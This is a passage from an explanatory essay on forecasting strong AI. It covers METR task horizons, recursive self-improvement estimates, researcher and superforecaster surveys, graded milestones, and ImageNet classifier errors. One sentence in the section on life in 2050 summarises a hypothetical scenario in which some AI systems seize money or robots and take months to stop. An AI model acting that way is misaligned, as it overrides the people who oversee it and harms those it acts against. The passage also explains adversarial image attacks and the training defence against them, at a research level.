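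Nathan Witkin rejects the method altogether. In *Against the METR graph*, he says he thinks METR's test shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers, though the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: they involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and seldom punish a mistake. He also objects that METR timed a very small group of people, drawn largely from its researchers' peers.

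Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has defended its central findings against such criticism. Some errors would do little harm to the forecast. If METR's figures for how long tasks take people were all three times too high, the true horizons would be a third as long, and the forecast dates would move by about six months. An error that grows with task length is worse because it changes the growth rate. If METR's guesses of how long its longest tasks take people were four times too high and the rest of its figures were right, two of the recent doublings would not have happened.

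In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty. One of the tasks, writing software to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts nearly 24 hours. But a task can take people a long time because it has many fiddly parts, and those parts may be easy for a machine. Models do fail more often on METR's longer tasks, so human time is some guide to what they find difficult there, though the relationship may be different for work in a kitchen or a courtroom.

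### If AI does the research

Forecasters who expect strong AI soonest usually add a feedback loop like Davidson's, in which AI speeds up AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027. It then helps build AI systems that are better at research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. In December 2025, the project's leaders pushed their dates back by several years. In April 2026, they moved the dates earlier, when they estimated that METR's horizon had recently been doubling every four to four and a half months.

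In a simple model of the loop, each month's worth of progress improves AI enough for it to add a further *r* months' worth. The total is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …. If *r* is below 1, this equals 1/(1 − *r*), and progress gets faster but still depends on what people contribute. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the process sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for progress to sustain itself.

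Two months later METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the extreme form of the feedback loop), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Extra computing power did not explain the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

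The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the acceleration is clear when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

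METR's estimate and Cunningham's conclusion can both be right. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, so *r* in the simple model is 0.4, a large effect but still well below 1. Forecasters disagree about whether *r* will keep rising as AI improves, and a single estimate isn't enough to resolve that.

AI's weak research judgement may limit how much it speeds up research. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to study, faster coding will speed up research only until they can't think of good experiments quickly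 enough. OpenAI reports that people are still central to its research.

### Life in 2050 after strong AI

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a decade-by-decade story in 2022 about a world in which transformative AI becomes affordable around 2036. In the 2020s, AI drafts emails, writes most code and makes realistic videos, while robots still struggle outside simulations. In the 2030s, robots replace plumbers and mechanics, and AI systems choose their own research projects. By the 2040s, AI produces more than half of the world's economic output, many people have stopped working, and some AI systems seize money or robots, and it takes months to stop them. Around 2050, there are more AGIs than people, and people are no longer really in charge.

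Hobbhahn had little confidence in the details and meant the story partly as an exercise in thinking through each step. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, asked him why superintelligence in the story took another ten or twenty years to arrive after AI had automated most AI research. In April 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that his timelines were too long and that he expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030.

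Bostrom's forecast that AI will do all science by 2050 allows more time than this. In the *Nature* feature, Adam reports that Bostrom expects AGI by 2050, and expects it to be able to answer most of the questions that interest scientists now and that science can answer in principle. If AGI came in 2030, laboratories would have twenty years to hand over the work. Alex Ayad, who co-founded a London firm that advises on future technology, told Adam that such laboratories might run day and night with the lights off because nobody would be in them. Ayad thought he could give a fairly good picture of AI in 2027 or 2028, but was not sure he could for 2030.

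## What surveys and forecasting panels say about mid-century

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times on when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, which is 19 years earlier than in the first survey.

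AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading venues. It drew on two conferences for the 2016 and 2022 surveys and has drawn on six conferences and journals since. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 answered, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake.

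| Survey | Answers | Even odds for every task (HLMI) | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts of the 2022 survey give 2060 for HLMI. The occupation dates for 2022 and 2023 come from Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about the survey.

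AI Impacts calculates these dates from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. It fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The resulting dates are not what a typical researcher answered. If half of the respondents were sure that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the other half were sure it never would, the reported date would be 2035. The real answers do vary widely. A plot of everybody's curves in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* shows that almost every combination of date and probability is close to somebody's answers.

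The HLMI date also moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. People who use all the evidence they have shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts, because they would already have made that revision. Different researchers answered each time, but as a group they seem to have been catching up with the evidence. They may still be behind, because METR's time horizon has grown from 40 minutes to about a work week since the last survey.

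Expert opinion has not always moved in this direction. Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, on when machines would be able to do most human professions, had a median of 2040 overall and 2050 among the most-cited researchers. Surveys on when machines will be able to do every task should give later dates, because that requires a much more capable machine. The first such survey, in 2016, did give a later date, but the latest one is back to roughly 2040.

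### Tasks and occupations

The table's last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the HLMI date, but it is between 56 and 105 years later.

The gap doesn't require any single researcher to be inconsistent, because AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some respondents and the occupation question to others. The occupation question also came at the end of a series about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, when respondents had just been thinking about which jobs would be automated last. Someone who has just named the clergy will probably give a late date for "all occupations". The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" may bring to mind customers, licences and trade unions,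 even though the question is only about whether such machines could be built. According to Portfolio, the researchers who run the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled view. They had improved a vision program or taught a robot arm to assemble cars, and may never have thought about the question in these terms. People in that position make up an answer on the spot, and small differences in wording can change it a lot.

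A smaller effect of the same kind appears within the HLMI question. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of HLMI will reach a given level, and asks others for the chance of HLMI by a given year. In 2022 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2051, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2068.

The range from 2042, the date for tasks, to 2098, the date for occupations, describes what these researchers think better than 2042 alone. Since 2022 the date for tasks has moved 17 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier, so the change of opinion is better supported than either date.

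The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if researchers worried about catastrophe were three times as likely to respond. If 40% of respondents were worried, the true share would be about 20%. The same bias could affect dates. If people who expected HLMI by 2042 were three times as likely to answer, a true share of 25% would appear as 50%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. But the latest survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These staff tend to expect strong AI sooner, so including more of them would probably make the date earlier.

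A small poll from October 2026 shows how much opinion may have moved since then. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must think both that AGI needs a discovery and that it is here or at most five years away. Brooks and LeCun give the need for a discovery as a reason to expect a long wait, but evidently not everyone sees it as one.

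### Superforecasters and the 2026 panel

Because people who publish papers about AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They debated their forecasts in teams for four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and the median expert gave a 45.5% chance. For 2030, the figures were 1% and 3%.

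Making one philosopher the judge is odd, but it avoids an argument over definitions. The institute could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2050, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. This encourages them to think hard about what a sensible person would conclude, and also to stay close to the group. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers about AGI shrank by 42%, while the spread among AI specialists tripled, though only five of them answered.

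The superforecasters' answers depended on wording too. They gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to unmask it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. In the same survey, about 26% of them gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by 2072), a gap too large for the two extra years to explain.

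The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the 20.5% is best read as the view of careful generalists just before the AI boom.

The institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, with the general public for comparison. Superforecasters also take part. The institute published the panel's AGI forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they will, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in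 2047.

It is easy to misread this as even odds of AGI by 2050. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, or that the panel never agrees it has. With that included, the chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%.

This is only approximate, because 80% and 50% are medians and may come from different people. Suppose there were three panelists:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
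|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's chance is 27%. The figures differ because panelist A thinks AGI will come soon or not at all. If the people most confident of AGI this century also expected it earliest, the multiplication would be exact. Most panelists probably fit that pattern better than A does, so 40% is a reasonable figure, but it could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

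Even so, 40% is nearly twice the superforecasters' figure from 2022. But it is lower than the AI Impacts survey would suggest, since respondents gave even odds by 2042 for machines that can do physical as well as mental work. Part of the difference may be that the forecast depends on most panelists agreeing that AGI exists, and they could argue about that for years after it arrives.

The experts disagree now. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disagreements about AI's future come mostly from different assumptions about how technology changes over long periods. If so, asking people who know more about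 neural networks won't necessarily produce a more accurate date.

The panel's questions about other people's opinions have also caused confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. A commenter objected that the institute had misreported the question, which asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario as best describing events. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" would answer 23%, even though they saw no chance that most of the panel would pick it.

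### Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI considerably earlier. Anyone can forecast on the site, which gives more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate. As Alexander summarises its two most popular AI questions, both require a single system that can pass a Turing test and explain its choices. The easier question also requires the system to pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires it to give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and build a Lego set.

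In October 2022, the Metaculus dates were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. By late July 2026, the site's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The harder date had moved about eight years closer, while the easier one had hardly changed despite the developments in AI over that period. One reason the easier date hardly changed may be that a system has to meet every condition, including the video game, and somebody has to run a suitable Turing test, so the forecast depends partly on whether anyone will bother to run one.

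Neither question requires a machine that can do every job, so an early Metaculus date is compatible with a later one for HLMI. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People who forecast AGI on a website in their spare time may also be unusually impressed by AI.

Metaculus has a measurable record, at least on short-term questions. Alexander cites data that the forecaster Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. On both the AI questions and the whole set, the site did much better than a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened. Its advantage was smaller on AI, with a score difference of 0.88 compared with 1.25 overall, though the AI questions may have been harder.

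### Milestones that have come due

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about narrower achievements. Alexander graded the 32 milestones from 2016 and found that the researchers had been too early on six and too late on six, which is a good result. The only outcome outside their 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

The 2022 survey's forecasts for the same milestones were far less accurate. All nine milestones reached by the time Alexander wrote came earlier than the median forecast, and eight came before the date by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance. The researchers expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

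Alexander's explanation is that people answer with a number of years that sounds right. He cites Platt's Law, the joke that strong AI is always 30 years away. If a hard problem always sounds six years away, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between the two surveys, the milestone dates moved later by a median of three years, about half the six years they would have moved if people had kept giving the same number of years. The HLMI forecasts don't follow this pattern, since they went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

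| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Alexander's grade in 2023 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group pictures of unseen kinds of object | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | Met in 2021 | Met |
| Recognise an object from one picture | 2024 | 2027 | Not met | Probably met |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 | Met |
| Write a bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not met | Apparently not met |
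| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not met | Met by 2025 |

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the full wording of each milestone, and some of the grades depend on it. The first milestone requires a system to train on labelled pictures and then sort pictures of completely different things into classes. The second requires it to see one labelled picture of, say, a platypus and then recognise platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person can. Current chatbots that accept pictures can often do this. But a fair test needs objects that were not in their training data, and few objects qualify because the data cover much of the internet. "Probably met" is therefore a judgement, and a strict grader could wait for a better test.

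The essay has to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016, plagiarism detectors were programs that look for copied passages, and AI essays pass these easily. Programs that try to detect AI writing came later and catch some AI essays, but the milestone doesn't mention such programs. The 2016 forecast was exactly right. The 2022 forecast was two years too late, even though the milestone was only months away at the time.

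No novel known to be machine-written appears to have reached the New York Times bestseller list. Even if one did, its success would be hard to interpret, because a publisher's advertising or curiosity about a book by a machine could put a mediocre novel there. Over six years, the researchers moved their forecast 14 years earlier even though no such book had appeared, so they were responding to AI's general progress.

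The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, well above the best human score. Researchers in 2016 had expected this to happen 26 years later than it did. According to VentureBeat, the 2023 survey's estimate for an AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was 27 years, or 2050. An AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was announced in November 2026. If it holds up, AI will have come close to this milestone 24 years early, although the question was about AI solving the problem itself, not helping to solve it.

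### Misses in both directions

Forecasters who specialise in short-term questions made similar mistakes. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how the best AI systems would score on several benchmarks in June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the forecasters expected about 13%, but the best system scored 50%. They hadn't expected a score that high until 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best system scored 67.5%.

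The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI specialists gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's model then earned gold with 35 of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The Brier scores are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, where 1 is the worst possible. One question proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that the superforecasters' 20.5% for 2050 was better than the experts' 45.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

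Some forecasts were too optimistic. Steinhardt's forecasters also predicted how accurately image classifiers would handle pictures subtly altered to fool them. They expected about 70%, and the best system reached about 67%, hardly better than the year before. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades well-known public predictions, counts four of its first five settled cases as misses, all because AI did less than predicted. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

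Forecasters have tended to be too cautious about AI's test scores and too bold about what it would do in hospitals and offices. Because HLMI is defined by ability, the record on test scores suggests that the survey dates may be too late. But HLMI also includes physical work, and the researchers' forecasts for that were sometimes too early. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2021, but Alexander found that none could in 2023.

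People are also too sure of their forecasts. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who works on AI, asked his readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, each given as a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the human participants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Two years before the contest results were due, Carlini (2025) showed in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Anyone could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain of being right. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad.

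### Asking how far AI has come

Around 2012, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get round these problems by asking experts about the past. Whenever he met an AI researcher with about twenty years in a subfield, he asked how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. Most said 5 to 10%, and few had noticed any acceleration. If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the remaining time is

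20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

years. That is 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%, so Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away.

His question has advantages, because researchers know the history of their own subfield much better than they know the future of AI as a whole, and they have less reason to give an exciting answer. But the calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption of a steady pace. If a subfield covered 5% of the distance in the last 20 years and then doubled its progress in each following 20-year period, it would finish in about 66 years instead of 380. Nobody knew the total distance, either, so a researcher who said 5% might as easily have said 20%.

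The method failed badly for language. A researcher who worked on machine translation in 2012 and answered 10% would have implied that human-level translation was 180 years away, but a single kind of system learned to translate, summarise and answer questions within about ten years. Hanson's calculation assumes that each subfield advances only through its own work, so it does not account for a method from one subfield replacing those used in the others.

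Hanson's method may still work for robots, whose slow progress would delay HLMI much more than it would delay strong AI. If Hanson asked researchers his question today, a language researcher would probably say that her subfield had covered most of the distance to human-level ability since 2006, while someone who works on robot hands might still say 10%.

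## Whether image classifiers will still make gross mistakes

Slime Mold Time Mold forecast that many classifiers will struggle to tell a dragonfly from a bus in 2050. They presumably meant the pair as a comic example of a gross mistake, one that no person with normal eyesight would make, so mixing up two breeds of terrier doesn't count. If they meant a classifier that only has to choose between those two names, the forecast was already wrong when they made it, because even a mediocre classifier from 2012 would have got nearly every clear photograph right.

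The forecast is still ambiguous. "Many classifiers" could mean the best systems or the ones people typically use, including old and cheap ones. The pictures could be ordinary photographs, unusual ones, or ones altered to fool the classifier. Having "a hard time" suggests frequent mistakes, so one absurd answer in ten thousand wouldn't make the forecast right.

### Error rates on ImageNet since 2012

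The longest record of classifiers' mistakes comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its best-known part has 1,000 categories, including dragonfly and school bus. Researchers train a classifier on about 1.3 million of these pictures and test it on others. A yearly competition counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses, but the usual measure today allows only one guess.

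| Year | System | Error with five guesses | Error with one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% | 37% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 19% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 17% |
| 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 2022 | CoCa | – | 9.0% |
| 2023 | EVA-02 | – | 8.7% |

The error with one guess fell from 37% to 9% in ten years and then almost stopped falling. EVA-02's small lead over CoCa may not be real, because the EVA-02 figure comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out pictures that show none of the 1,000 categories. The competition ended in 2017, when researchers generally agreed that the task was mostly solved, according to the AI research news site Synced (2019).

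By then many people were calling the machines superhuman. They were comparing them with a human error rate of 5.1%, with five guesses per picture, which came from one person. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more. A second person, who labelled 258, got 12% of them wrong. Most of Karpathy's mistakes came from confusing similar species or breeds, or from overlooking that a category existed. A classifier can't forget a category. The machines had therefore overtaken him mainly at remembering a thousand categories, many of them dog breeds, so their lower error rate is little evidence about whether they make gross mistakes.

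Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues made a better comparison in 2020. They trained five people for the task and accepted any correct label when a picture showed several things. Only the newest models did as well as the best person. On the 590 object categories, which exclude animals and plants, people still scored 4 percentage points higher than the best model.

### Why the curve went flat

Lucas Beyer and colleagues asked in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) whether the later gains were real. They checked the labels of the 50,000 test pictures, keeping the old label if six classifiers all agreed with it and having five people review the rest. Judged by the new labels, the best classifiers had begun to be right more often than the old labels. A gain on the old labels had also become a weaker sign of a gain on the new ones.

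Volkov and colleagues went further and had seven trained annotators relabel the whole test set from scratch. They found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong. In 3.8% of the pictures, nothing belonged to any of the 1,000 categories. In others, the label named the wrong thing, such as "pier" for a suspension bridge. One snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

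A third of the pictures also show objects from more than one category. One shows a computer mouse on a desk with a keyboard and a mobile phone. Its old label is "computer mouse", so a classifier that labels it "computer keyboard" is marked wrong.

These numbers explain most of the flat curve. Of the 48,114 pictures that do show something from the list, the old label is right for 43,964, or 91.4%. A perfect classifier could therefore score at most 91.4% by the old labels, and EVA-02 scored 91.3%.

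But EVA-02 does make mistakes, so it can only have come this close by repeating errors in the answer key. Its results on the separate groups of pictures imply that it gave the wrong old label for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrongly labelled pictures, about a third. It probably did so because its developers trained it on ImageNet pictures with similar errors. The same problem weakens the method that Beyer and colleagues used, since six classifiers can agree on a wrong label that they have all learned.

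A flat score can hide a large improvement. Suppose that 8.6% of the labels are wrong, as in these 48,114 pictures. An older classifier is right on 94% of the correctly labelled pictures and repeats the wrong label on a third of the others. It scores

0.914 × 94% + 0.086 × 33% = 88.8%

A newer one is right on 97% of the correctly labelled pictures and never repeats a wrong label. It scores

0.914 × 97% = 88.7%

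The newer classifier makes half as many mistakes on the well-labelled pictures, but the scores do not show this improvement.

EVA-02 correctly classifies 96.9% of the 28,685 pictures that show one kind of object and have a label that both old and new annotators accept. EfficientNetV2, an older and more ordinary classifier, gets 93.8% of them right. These are probably the fairest figures for ordinary photographs.

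The new labels aren't final either. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and they could see suggestions from AI models while they worked. Estimates of the share of pictures that need several labels have ranged from 11% to 33%, partly because the count depends on how closely people look. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but gave this up when the annotators started zooming in on socks a few dozen pixels wide. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, mentions an estimate that 20% of the test labels are wrong and describes copies of the same photograph that each have a different label.

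The forecast depends on what kind of mistakes remain. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues at Google had experts review every remaining mistake of a few top models. The models were right on more than 97% of pictures when any valid label counted. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. Forty per cent of 3% is about 1.2%, or one picture in eighty. Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 of the worst cases into a test on which they thought a model should be nearly perfect.

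In the year of the forecast, the best classifiers made obvious mistakes on around 1% of ordinary photographs. That rate is too low to count as "a hard time", and mistakes that are obvious to an expert reviewer are often much less silly than labelling a dragonfly as a bus.

### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

ImageNet's test pictures are mostly clear close-ups, and they come from the same sources as the training pictures. Classifiers in use have to handle fog, clutter and strange angles. This difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

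Even a small shift in the data can make classifiers less accurate. In 2019 researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers did noticeably worse on it, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) calls the drop unexplained. Bad labels explain part of the drop, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are wrong. But they can't explain all of it, because Shankar's five people did equally well on both sets, with corrected labels, while every model did worse on the new one.

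In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced a much harder test, ImageNet-A, made of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet categories, including dragonfly and school bus, that are so different that confusing any two would be a gross mistake. They downloaded photographs from public sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and discarded a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled it correctly or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. From the rest, they picked 7,500 clear pictures by hand.

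Their worked example is dragonflies. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs, and 8,925 of them, or 11%, passed the filter, though some of these were surely bad photographs. For variety, they then kept at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, which left 1,452, and chose 80 of those. If the limit of 15 applied to each wrong answer, the classifiers had given dragonflies at least 97 different wrong names.

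MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI could help make it* (2019) reported that an image classifier labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover. Another dragonfly was labelled a banana, and Gizmodo relayed the researchers' guess that a nearby yellow shovel caused the mistake. These errors are as strange as mistaking a dragonfly for a bus, as in the forecast's joke. The classifiers commonly used in 2019 made errors this gross on about one dragonfly photograph in ten, or somewhat fewer if bad photographs are excluded.

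Classifiers seem to make gross mistakes because they learn to associate a name with the whole picture, including the background and the colours. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers that associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. One classifier's label for a swimming alligator changed from frame to frame between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested the explanation by having a system locate the object before naming it. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose to 54%, well above that of ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found the same dependence when they cut each labelled object out of its picture and tested models on the object alone. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%, while that of Gemma 4, a general model from Google that takes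 both pictures and text, fell only from 75% to 60%. Many of the cut-out objects were small and blurred, which makes the test harder for anyone.

| System | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 (2016) | 2.2% |
| DeiT-base (2020) | 28.2% |
| Object located first (2021) | 54.0% |
| CoCa (2022) | 90.2% |
| People, estimated | about 90% |

ResNet-50's score means little, because Hendrycks and colleagues had removed every picture it classified correctly. They didn't use DenseNet-121 to choose the pictures, but it did just as badly, although such classifiers get at least 90% on ordinary pictures from the same 200 classes. Extra training didn't seem to help much at first. Training ResNet-50 on ten times as much labelled data raised its accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

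Google published CoCa in May 2022, four months after the forecast. The company had trained the model on billions of captioned or labelled pictures, and it matched the estimate of human performance without any training on ImageNet's own pictures.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. The human estimate comes from the graduate students who built the test. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 labels are wrong, so a score above about 94% would be suspicious. The photographs were already on the public web, and some may have been in CoCa's training data. Most importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures that classifiers of 2015 would get wrong, and anyone could build a new set in the same way for CoCa. Such a set would show that gross mistakes still exist, but not how often they happen. Measuring that would require counting what share of a large, unfiltered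 set of photographs gets through the filter, as the 81,413 dragonfly photographs allow for ResNet-50. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a current model.

### Pictures altered to fool the machine

An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has changed, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's scores, nudges every pixel in the harmful direction and repeats this a few times. The main defence is to attack the training pictures too, so that the classifier learns from the altered versions. In symbols, the developers look for

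min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label and *δ* is the attacker's change. *L* measures how wrong the classifier *f* is, and *θ* is the set of numbers in *f* that can be adjusted. The attacker chooses *δ* to make *L* as large as possible, and the developers choose *θ* to make that maximum as small as they can. In the standard test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, about 3%.

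In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured a trend for this problem and extended it, which is almost exactly what Slime Mold Time Mold claimed to be doing for classifiers in general. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frog, horse and truck, on which the best classifiers get close to 100% when nobody tampers with the pictures. They trained many classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data, including artificial pictures of varying quality, and fitted curves to the results. Their best classifier got 93.7% of the normal pictures right and 73.7% of the attacked ones.

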